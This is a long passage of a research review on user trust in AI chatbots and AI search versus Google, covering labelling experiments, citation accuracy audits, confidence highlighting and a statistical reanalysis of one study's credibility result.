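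Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024 and got a similar result. The median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for both search engines and chatbots. The comparison is coarse because medians on a 5-point scale can hide moderate differences and only 63 respondents had used a chatbot for health information. Despite the similar trust ratings, a smaller share of chatbot users (48.4%) than search engine users (63.2%) said they had followed the tool's advice.

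Outside health, there is less direct evidence, and it is mixed. *The paradox of information abundance* (2025) describes an experiment with how-to questions in which participants found ChatGPT's detailed answers more trustworthy and informative than Google's shorter ones, but did better on a surprise memory test with the Google answers. In the August 2026 field experiment on everyday searching, using only Google's AI Mode for a week lowered ratings of trust. A British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), found that people generally trusted AI models less than online search across the topics it covered.

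### Rating the text and rating the tool

AI systems tend to do better when people rate a particular answer, especially if they don't know where it came from. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients rated answers to common questions about four diseases without knowing whether they came from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet or Google Search. They scored the answers for empathy, comprehensibility, trustworthiness and overall impression. Google Search came last in 11 of the 16 comparisons (four scores for each of four diseases). The differences were often small, however, and patients did not agree much with one another.

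*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the 21-person study, tested separately how a text and its stated source affect trust. The 142 participants received health information written by either an AI model or health professionals, with a label attributing it to one or the other regardless of who had written it. They trusted the AI model's text more than the professionals' text, but trusted information less when the label attributed it to AI.

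In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people true and false health information in one of three formats: an AI model's response, an online news article or a forum discussion. People could generally tell true from false, but they found the false information more credible in the AI and forum formats than in the news format. Some of the credibility of AI answers may thus come from their format, which may make wrong answers more credible as much as right ones.

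In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 participants to think aloud while solving health tasks with an interface that offered both web search and AI chat. Participants often misplaced their trust in both, but particularly in the chat, because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect. Some reached the wrong answer and were more confident than when they started.

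The early result in ChatGPT's favour therefore holds only in part. People often find AI-written answers more trustworthy than what a search engine shows them, but the larger studies do not support the broader claim that people who have used both tools trust ChatGPT more than Google. The 21-person study did find higher trust in ChatGPT as a tool, but participants gave that rating minutes after reading three of its answers, so they may partly have been rating those answers.

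### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies were about health and still disagreed, so topic can't explain much of the conflict. The British survey also found lower trust in AI models than in online search on a range of subjects, so health doesn't look like a special case. What people want from the tool may matter more. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, asked 500 Americans how comfortable they would be using an AI model and traditional search for five health-related tasks. They consistently preferred the AI model only for emotional companionship, and rated it worst for medical questions. The questions in the 21-person study were all requests for information, which may be why the type of question made no difference there.

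Differences between the samples also do little to explain why the two small studies had different results. Both relied heavily on people in or from higher education, yet one group rated ChatGPT higher and the other was sceptical. The surveys used online panels, whose members tend to be comfortable with technology. If that affects the comparison, it should favour chatbots as the newer tool, but the surveys found no lead for them.

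Warning people beforehand is more promising. Sundar notes that participants in his group's study had been "bombarded" with information about the shortcomings of generative AI, and an experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much such information can matter. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards describing specific risks, each with an example of an AI model giving a poor answer to a health question. Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations and rated their trust in AI models for health information.

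The average rating was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. This drop of 0.40 is larger than ChatGPT's lead of 0.27 as a tool in the 21-person study. The scales and participants were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but warnings could plausibly reverse a small lead. The cards also made people less comfortable with AI models relative to search for medical questions. That is partly to be expected, because the researchers warned them about AI and not about bad web pages. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, since participants gave their ratings in the same session.

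The results probably also depend on whether people used the tools during the study or only talked about them. People who rate a chatbot right after using it, as in the 2023 experiment, usually don't yet know of any errors. People looking back over months of use may remember errors they discovered later, as the participant with the false references did. This would explain why ChatGPT came out ahead in a lab study but not in the surveys of past use.

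But using a chatbot doesn't reliably make people favour it, as the week with AI Mode showed. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) had 97 Australians use either Microsoft Copilot or Google to find health services and benefits. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% and 65.9%, but people who had used Google were more willing to adopt their tool. The study had no trust scale, so it only indirectly suggests that hands-on experience is not enough to make people favour a chatbot over traditional search.

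Chatbots that search the web also now provide references, which participants in the two small studies complained were missing from ChatGPT's answers. If missing references were the main obstacle, people should by now trust AI tools as much as search engines. The British survey and the AI Mode experiment, both from 2026, show little sign of this.

When people gave their ratings and what they rated seem to explain more than topic or sample, and warnings may explain some of the rest. The existing studies can't separate these influences, because the people who had just used ChatGPT were also the ones who rated specific answers, and the most heavily warned group only discussed ChatGPT. A better experiment would have every participant use both tools, warn a random half about errors in each, and ask them all to rate the answers and the tools separately. Repeating the questions about the tools after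 a month of ordinary use would show whether any early lead for the chatbot lasts.

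## Does the same text seem less credible when labelled as AI?

People often rate a text as slightly less accurate or trustworthy when a label attributes it to AI. The evidence for this is stronger for news articles and health advice than for search answers. In the largest experiment on search answers, the difference in credibility was 0.043 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

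Comparisons of ChatGPT with Google can't isolate the effect of a label, because the two tools show people different text. People might rate ChatGPT highly because it writes clearly, or poorly because they distrust AI. If randomly assigned groups read identical text, any difference in their ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the label or the layout.

### How Li and Aral compared AI with traditional search

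Li and Aral ran their experiment from 20 March to 2 April 2024 with 4,927 American adults, recruited through Prolific to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. In January they had entered nine queries into Google and saved the text of the AI answers. Five queries were about disputed policies: gun control, universal healthcare, immigration, civilian oversight of the police and taxes on the wealthy. The other four were about policy to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harmful effects of climate change.

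Participants were randomly assigned to one of six groups. The AI group read the answers without references and was told that generative AI had created them. The "traditional search" group read the same AI-written text laid out as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not created it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) describes featured snippets as information that Google extracts from web pages and highlights at the top of the results. The other groups saw AI answers with references, confidence highlighting, feedback from other users or an explanation of the technology.

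Each participant read all nine answers in random order, one per page. After each answer, they rated it on five seven-point items, such as accuracy and completeness, and the average of the five is the credibility rating. On a sixth item, they indicated whether they would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

The label and the layout changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A snippet box might look more authoritative than an AI panel because people have seen it for years, or less authoritative because it looks dated. A design with four groups, one for each combination of label and layout, would separate the two effects.

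Participants also did no searching, since they didn't choose the queries, had no list of links to compare and had no particular need for the answers. The "traditional search" group judged an AI answer presented as something else. The experiment therefore measures how people judge a finished passage when they believe that AI did or did not write it, which is much narrower than whether they trust a search engine. Li and Aral noticed errors in two of the nine answers. The answer on inflation, for instance, included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are measures against deflation.

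### A difference of 0.043 points

The traditional search group rated the answers 0.043 points higher on average, with a standard error of 0.020 (roughly how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants). A difference of that size would result if about one reader in five rated one of the five items a single point higher. The group's willingness to share was 0.141 points higher, with a standard error of 0.028.

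Li and Aral write that participants "trust GenAI search less than traditional search on average". Their main analysis seems to support this. The estimate of 0.043 is 2.15 times its standard error of 0.020, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.03).

Li and Aral ran a second test, which gave a different result. They randomly reshuffled which participants belonged to which group and recalculated the difference, repeating this 500 times. Because the shuffled groups are arbitrary, any difference between them is due to chance. Differences at least as large as the real one appeared in 27.2% of the shuffles for credibility (p = 0.272) and 2.4% for sharing (p = 0.024). Li and Aral acknowledge in the body of the paper that the credibility result is the one exception among their main results, but they state the credibility finding without a caveat in the abstract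 and conclusion.

The evidence for the sharing result is stronger, but sharing is not quite the same as perceived credibility. A person might believe an answer and still feel awkward about sending a friend something an AI system wrote. The experiment did not establish a difference in perceived credibility.

Li and Aral do not seem to have published a later version that resolves this. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, still cite the 2025 preprint and repeat its finding about references, but not its comparison of AI and traditional search.

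### Why nine ratings from one person are not nine pieces of evidence

The 1,656 people in the two groups gave nine ratings each, for a total of 14,904. The main analysis treated each rating as if it had come from a different person. But some people rate more generously than others, so one person's ratings tend to be similar. If chance puts a few extra generous raters in one group, each of them raises its average with nine ratings rather than one.

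A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each person gives *m* ratings, and any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of *r*. The true standard error of the difference between groups is then larger than the naive one by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Here *m* is 9. If a person's ratings were unrelated (*r* = 0), the factor would be 1 and the main analysis would be right. If everyone gave the same rating nine times (*r* = 1), the factor would be 3, and nine ratings would be worth no more than one. For the credibility result, the formula gives:

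| Correlation between a person's ratings | Inflation factor | Standard error | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.039 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 2.24 | 0.045 | 0.34 |

A correlation of about 0.35 between ratings by the same person would reconcile the two tests. A p-value of 0.272 corresponds to a difference of 1.10 standard errors, whereas the main analysis gave 2.15. The standard error would therefore have to be about 1.95 times as large, and solving 1 + 8*r* = 1.95² gives *r* ≈ 0.35. This value is calculated from the published figures, and Li and Aral do not report it. The shuffling test avoids the problem because it keeps each person's nine ratings together when it moves people between groups.

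Other data suggest that a correlation of 0.35 is realistic. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on health information, each of the 142 participants rated three texts with a human label and three with an AI label. The correlation between a participant's two averages was 0.47 for texts by professionals and 0.65 for texts by an AI model. Averages correlate more strongly than single ratings because they are steadier, so the equivalent correlations for pairs of single ratings are roughly 0.23 and 0.38. Any correlation above about 0.03 makes the credibility result non-significant, so the exact value hardly matters.

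For willingness to share, the correlation would need to be about 0.5, which is also plausible because people differ a lot in how much they share.

With the larger standard error of 0.039, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in credibility runs from about −0.03 to 0.12 points. The label and layout together may have had a small effect or none, but a large one is unlikely, since even 0.12 points is only 2% of the scale's range. An experiment with the same design would need nearly 11,000 people across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.043. It would hardly be worth the expense, because such a small difference would probably change very little about how people use an answer.

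### Changing the layout without adding a label

Huschens and colleagues tested layout separately in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, a survey of 606 English speakers in July 2023. Each participant read four short encyclopedia texts, two from Wikipedia and two of about the same length written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The topics were the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. About a third of participants saw the texts in a copy of ChatGPT's interface, a third in a copy of Wikipedia's, and a third as plain text. The researchers checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major mistakes. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well 11 adjectives, such as "accurate", "honest" and "clear", described each text.

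The layout made no detectable difference. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 in all three groups, and ratings for competence, clarity and engagement were also very close. This is some evidence that the snippet layout was not hiding a large label effect in the search experiment, although neither ChatGPT's interface nor Wikipedia's looks much like a snippet.

The actual author of the text made some difference. Participants rated the ChatGPT and Wikipedia texts about equally for competence and trustworthiness, but found the ChatGPT texts clearer (effect size 0.26) and more engaging (0.13), on a measure where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 medium. Participants also read the ChatGPT texts slightly faster without making more mistakes on comprehension questions. Because the texts themselves were worded differently, these results show a preference for ChatGPT's writing, not for AI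 as a source.

Huschens and colleagues conclude that people find ChatGPT's texts as credible as human ones even when they know where the texts come from, but their survey doesn't quite show this. The ChatGPT interface only implied that AI had written the text, and the researchers don't report asking participants who they thought the author was. Half the texts in that interface came from Wikipedia. The texts were also accurate and uncontroversial, so readers had little reason to doubt them whatever the source.

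The groups of about 200 people were large enough to detect a moderate effect but not a tiny one. A rough calculation suggests the survey had about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.17-point gap in trustworthiness between two of the layouts.

### Where an explicit label lowered ratings

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tests the effect of an explicit label more cleanly. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults each saw one of two articles about universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone, on a page that resembled the BBC News website. One article covered only the policy's benefits, and the other also covered its costs. For about half the participants, the page ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Each article had the same words and layout with and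 without the label.

The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (p < .001), or 4.1% of the scale's range. Each participant read one article and rated its accuracy once, so repeated ratings can't have exaggerated the result. The participants came from a random sample of postal addresses, which makes them more representative than people who sign up for online studies. But the experiment covered only one policy, and the label may have seemed especially jarring on a page that looked like the BBC's.

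Half the participants first read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism. Wang and colleagues expected this to strengthen the effect of the label, but the introduction weakened it. Based on their figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. They suggest that the introduction made generative AI seem more normal. At the time, 53% of the participants who were asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

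Sun and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap for health information. They took answers by certified professionals from an existing collection and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length to the same questions. Each participant's answers all came from the same kind of author, so half of the labels ("AI" or "human professionals") were false, and participants didn't know this was possible. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.04 with the human label and 3.82 with the AI label. This 0.22-point gap is nearly three times the gap between actual authors, where GPT-4's answers were trusted 0.08 points more than the professionals'.

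Participants disagreed about how much the label mattered. One wrote, "AI label makes me trust it less", while another said the label made no difference. Over 90% of participants were under 35, so the averages may not hold for older people.

### Less credible than what?

Whether an AI label appears to reduce trust depends on what it is compared with. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged online comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Among participants who correctly identified their label, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. The gap between the human and AI labels was large and significant, but the AI label did no worse than no label, so the gap seems to come from the human label adding credibility rather than the AI label reducing it.

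This seems to conflict with the British experiment, where a labelled article did worse than an unlabelled one. Readers' assumptions may explain the difference. People probably assume that a journalist wrote an unlabelled article on a BBC-style page, whereas an anonymous comment has no such advantage for a label to remove.

The same reasoning helps explain why the gap for search answers was so small. Sun and colleagues compared AI with health professionals, who have an obvious claim to expertise. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a similar result from an experiment with 1,502 American adults, although trust depended most on how intuitive the advice seemed. In Li and Aral's experiment, the traditional search group learned only that AI had not created the text. They weren't told who had, and people may not trust an unnamed web page much more than an AI model.

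It may also matter whether people see both kinds of label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written text when they believe only some of what they are reading comes from AI. Participants in the health experiment saw both labels within a few minutes, which encouraged them to compare the two, whereas those in the search experiment saw nine answers, all with the same label. To test this explanation, researchers could use the same texts throughout and randomly assign people to see either a mixture of labels or only one.

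Some experiments have found that labelling text as AI-written makes little or no difference to its credibility. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, asked people to evaluate news articles or social media posts labelled as written by AI or by humans. Participants found them about equally credible overall, though social media posts seemed slightly more credible with a human label. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which labelling content as AI-generated had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility, whether the content was AI-generated misinformation or human-written.

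### From labelled passages to real searches

Familiarity with AI is another possible reason for the small gap in the search experiment. About 85% of Li and Aral's participants had used generative AI, and 68% had used an AI search tool. All participants read a brief introduction to Google's AI answers before they began. In the British experiment, an introduction to AI cut the effect of the label by about two-thirds. The two introductions differed, but both would have made the label less surprising.

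People now see AI answers in search more often than they did in early 2024. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, and the share that produced an AI answer in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. If familiarity reduces the credibility penalty for AI labels, the penalty may have shrunk since the labelling experiments. But regular users have also had more chances to catch AI making mistakes, which could increase it.

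A results page also mixes AI text with links to human-written pages, so the Replicant Effect should appear there. But a label can have this effect only if people notice it. The label was obvious to participants in these experiments, whereas Xu and colleagues point out that many people who read Google's AI summaries may not realise that AI wrote them.

A text may still influence people who notice its label and rate it lower. In the British experiment, the label made the article seem less accurate but had no detectable effect on support for universal basic income. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on disputed health issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its position than those who saw no summary.

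## Citations, confidence marks and other signals beside an answer

Besides labeling an answer as AI-written, designers can show signals meant to help readers decide whether to believe it. Links point to sources, confidence marks separate well-supported statements from doubtful ones, ratings show what other users thought, and explanations describe how the system works. In experiments, links usually make answers seem slightly more credible, while marking only the doubtful statements makes answers seem clearly less credible. Few readers open the links, so a bad source can raise an answer's credibility almost as much as a good one.

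Li and Aral tested all four signals in the experiment described in the previous section. Each group saw the same AI answers, and the results below are in points on a seven-point scale:

| Signal | Compared with | Credibility | Willingness to share | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | No links | +0.091 | +0.121 | Yes |
| One faulty link | Original links | −0.021 | −0.008 | No |
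| Confidence highlighting | No highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 | Yes |
| Only doubtful statements highlighted | Both kinds highlighted | −0.338 | −0.490 | Yes |
| Feedback from other users | No feedback | +0.018 | +0.022 | No |
| Negative feedback | Positive feedback | −0.213 | −0.286 | Yes |
| Explanation of the system | No explanation | −0.011 | +0.011 | No |

### Links make answers slightly more credible

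The gain from links was only 1.5% of the scale's range, but it held up when Li and Aral reshuffled participants between groups (p = 0.030). The difference between AI and traditional search did not. Links clearly raised credibility for three of the nine questions, including one about inflation, where the answer mistakenly recommended measures against deflation. That answer cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", which could have alerted readers to the mistake.

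Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a larger effect of citations on trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, shown as bracketed numbers. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

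This analysis, like Li and Aral's main one, treated each person's ratings as independent. The overall advantage of citations is still significant after correcting for this with the same within-person correlation of 0.35 (p ≈ 0.02), but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Why faulty links made so little difference

In some answers, Li and Aral also replaced one link with a faulty one. For five questions the new link was broken, and for two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. They left out the other two questions because their original references were already wrong. Answers with a faulty link scored 0.021 points lower, with a standard error of 0.014, so the true effect could easily be zero.

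Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they changed only one link in an answer and left any others as they were. It doesn't show how people would react if most of the links were bad.

A broken link looks the same as a working one until someone clicks it. Participants who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per page than those who didn't, and spent about six seconds longer there. Even if every extra click opened a link, they opened only about one link for every three answers. If one participant in ten opened the faulty link and rated the answer half a point lower as a result, the average rating would fall by 0.05 points, which is about the largest drop consistent with the data. The participants who found the fault may therefore have cared about it quite a lot.

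Participants clicked most and took longest on the first question, so Li and Aral checked whether a faulty link mattered more there. They found a drop of 0.028 points, but the standard error was 0.089, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.15. The estimate for irrelevant links is nearly as imprecise (−0.009, with a standard error of 0.066). Both ranges include drops larger than the entire gain from adding links, so neither result is good evidence that attentive readers ignore bad sources.

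Ding and colleagues gave some participants only random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. After adjusting for demographics, they found that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none, and that trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. Ding and colleagues state in the abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their only direct test of random citations against none covers answers where participants had checked a citation. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

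The gap between valid and random citations is hard to explain. Participants had to hover over a citation's number to see its web address, and they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. In the rest, valid and random citations looked identical. For checking alone to cause the gap, people who discovered a random citation would have had to lower their rating by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points below cited answers in general, and trust did not fall on later questions either. Chance differences between the people in the two groups probably account for much of the gap.

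### Number, placement and type of source

When people compare two answers side by side, they tend to prefer the one with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and chose between answers from two unnamed AI search systems. The number of cited sources had a coefficient of 0.209 in the paper's model, which means that an answer one standard deviation ahead on citations would win roughly 55% of the time if the two were otherwise equal.

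The researchers then used an AI model to check whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the claims beside them. Votes rose almost equally with the number of supporting citations (0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds. Users also preferred longer answers, so the apparent appeal of irrelevant citations may be partly due to the accompanying text.

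The type of source mattered less than the number. Users slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the rejected answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for current events. If so, users were responding to relevance rather than Wikipedia's reputation.

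Experts seem more discriminating about citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting platform for questions about scientific literature, where users clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. Compared with its rival, an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, and an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. *OmniScientist* (2025), however, reports that answers with more citations consistently scored higher on a different science platform.

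The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of citation count while holding diversity constant. Extra citations that add no diversity will often be repeat references to the same few papers, and researchers could reasonably dislike those while still welcoming new sources. In a second, much smaller dataset, judges also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list. They may have reacted to this fault because they could see it without opening a source.

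The placement of sources has made little difference to credibility so far. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people researched a disputed topic with an AI system and wrote a short essay. Some saw no sources, while the others saw them in a list they had to expand, in a pop-up card, below the answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. None of the four layouts had a significant overall effect on credibility. But with only about 80 people per layout, the experiment was too small to detect an effect the size of the one Li and Aral found.

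There was weak evidence that the sidebar made answers more credible as the number of citations grew. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared the four layouts with sources again, with 372 new participants, and found no such pattern for trust. Layout had no significant effect on trust, perceived transparency or confidence, even though participants had a reason to look at the sources because their essays had to cite at least four.

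The sidebar may affect people in ways that credibility ratings miss. In the 2025 experiment, people who used it came to agree more with claims about their topic. In the 2026 experiment, sidebar users' essays scored higher for critical thinking as the AI system cited more sources, while scores with the other layouts stayed flat or fell. The researchers tested many combinations of layout and outcome in both experiments, so these results need repeating.

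### How often the sources support the answer

A cited page may not exist, may be about something else, or may be on topic but not contain the claim. The last problem is the hardest to notice, because the reader has to open the page and look for the claim.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) with showing that early AI search tools often cited sources that didn't support their claims. Liu and colleagues also introduced two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer with one fully supported claim and nine uncited ones has high precision but low recall.

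In a March 2025 test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The team used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

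In a test that asked AI search tools who had published a given passage, the tools invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. According to Fortune (2025), all of them except Microsoft's Copilot were more likely to answer wrongly than to decline to answer. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Few people search this way, so the test doesn't show how often citations fail in normal use. The tools have also changed a great deal since then.

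More recent audits mostly find that the cited pages are real but only partly support the text. In their 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims. The cited sites averaged 0.732 on a 0-to-1 credibility scale based on ratings by experts and the public, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same search pages. But a site's credibility was almost uncorrelated with whether it supported the claim (about 0.045). A citation to a respected newspaper therefore gives readers very little reason to trust that the newspaper supports the summary.

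The company Oumi reported a much higher failure rate for whole answers. According to Search Engine Land, its test used 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In a statement quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches.

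The two audits' figures of 11% and 56% conflict less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues counted individual claims and Oumi counted whole answers. The average AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' audit had about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain summaries, which would lower this figure, but a failure rate above 50% for whole answers is still plausible. An unsupported claim may also be true, as all the answers in Oumi's 56% were, but the reader can't confirm it from the cited page.

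The problem also affects "deep research" agents, AI systems that search many pages and write a long report. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compares 14 AI models as agents and finds that factual support is the weakest part of their citations. When the agents searched more deeply, their links were about as likely to work and be on topic, but the pages supported fewer of the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 test based on real user requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figure doesn't mean citations got worse.

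Trusting an answer more because it has citations can be reasonable if cited answers are more accurate on average. But for trust to be calibrated, citations must also increase it more when they support the answer than when they don't. There is little sign of this outside groups of experts. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. They hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system tested.

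### Highlighting doubtful statements

Confidence marks could help where links fail, because readers can see them without opening anything. Li and Aral modelled theirs on a feature of Google's Bard chatbot, now called Gemini. Green highlighting meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, while orange meant that it had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant. The colours therefore indicated whether other web pages agreed, although Li and Aral describe them as showing the AI system's confidence. The two can differ, because a model can be very confident about a statement that every other source contradicts.

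The researchers marked the statements by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for statements for which they had found conflicting evidence online. Each participant saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange.

Highlighting lowered credibility by 0.157 points on average. The study's figures suggest that nearly all of this drop came from the orange-only version, although Li and Aral write that both versions lowered credibility. Orange-only answers scored 0.338 points lower than those with both colours. If each version appeared about half the time, an average drop of 0.157 across the two would put orange-only answers about 0.33 points below answers with no highlighting, and those with both colours almost level with them. Marking doubtful statements does not seem to lower an answer's credibility much as long as the well-supported ones are marked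 too.

A company that wants people to trust its answers might well see the lower ratings as a failure and drop the orange marks. But the marked statements had evidence against them, so readers had good reason to become more doubtful. Li and Aral also cite earlier work in which similar highlighting alerted shoppers to potentially misleading information from an AI search tool.

Still, a lower rating does not show that readers were better calibrated. If an answer contains one well-supported statement and one doubtful one, a well-calibrated reader would doubt only the second, while a less careful reader might dismiss both. Either could give the whole answer the same lower rating, and Li and Aral asked only about whole answers. The difference in ratings between the two versions is a reason for caution, because both had the same text and the same doubtful statements. Without the green marks, some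 readers may have taken the orange ones as a warning about the whole answer, and some may have reasonably wondered whether anyone had checked the unmarked statements.

The results for individual questions don't show whether highlighting lowers belief only where it should, but asking people to rate each statement separately would. Highlighting significantly lowered credibility for five of the nine answers, including both of those in which Li and Aral had noticed errors. But it also did so for the answer on climate change, the topic that participants trusted most. Five answers picked at random would include both faulty ones 28% of the time.

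### Feedback from other users

People often check reviews before they buy something or choose a restaurant, and a rating from other users could play the same role for an AI answer. Li and Aral added a line stating what percentage of users had found AI-generated information on the topic helpful. They picked the number at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others.

Feedback made almost no difference to credibility on average (+0.018 points) because positive and negative feedback had opposite effects. Answers with negative feedback scored 0.213 points below those with positive feedback. If the two kinds were about equally common, positive feedback raised credibility by about 0.12 points compared with no feedback, and negative feedback lowered it by about 0.09. Positive feedback (a high percentage) therefore raised credibility at least as much as links did.

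Because the numbers were random, they contained no information about the answers, and every change they caused made trust less calibrated. Genuine feedback might do better, but users can easily find a wrong answer helpful if they never discover the mistake. The line also referred to AI-generated information on the topic, not to the answer on the screen, and many readers may have missed the difference.

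### Explaining how the system works

One group read a short text based on Google's introduction to its AI search feature before rating any answers. According to the text, the system backs up its output with high-quality web results, which reduces made-up information, but it can still misread sources or show bias. The text had no detectable effect on credibility, on average or for any of the nine questions. It raised credibility among people who had never used generative AI, who probably had the most to learn from it.

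The text may have had little effect partly because it mentioned both strengths and weaknesses and because every group had already read a brief introduction to Google's AI answers. It also described the system in general and gave readers no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhou and colleagues' warning cards did lower trust, perhaps because they gave concrete examples of poor answers. But these cards also concerned AI models in general, so they could make people more cautious without helping them find the mistake in a particular answer.

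## Conversational style, warmth and human-likeness

A chatbot's manner is part of its answer, so readers can't ignore it the way they can ignore a link or a confidence mark. Recent experiments have found that making a chatbot seem more competent increases people's trust in it, but making it seem more human generally does not. Many researchers suspect that people trust chatbots because they seem human, but these experiments give that idea little support.

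The word "conversational" covers turn-taking, warmth and human-likeness, which don't always occur together. Turn-taking lets the user object or ask a follow-up question. Warmth can come from greetings, praise and emojis. A chatbot can also seem human, for instance because it has a name and an informal style. A chatbot that takes turns can still be curt, and even a web page with no turn-taking can be warm.

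Conversational style, warmth and human-likeness could each raise trust without making the answer more accurate. Someone who questions a chatbot's advice about tetanus boosters may stop doubting it after a fluent reply, even if the reply is also wrong. Friendly words may suggest good intentions. Someone who partly thinks of the chatbot as a person may expect it to hesitate when it is unsure, and so take a smooth answer as a sign of knowledge. The effect of turn-taking is the hardest to study because users can also add useful information as they talk, as when someone mentions that they live in Edinburgh.

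### Daily users of ChatGPT and Google

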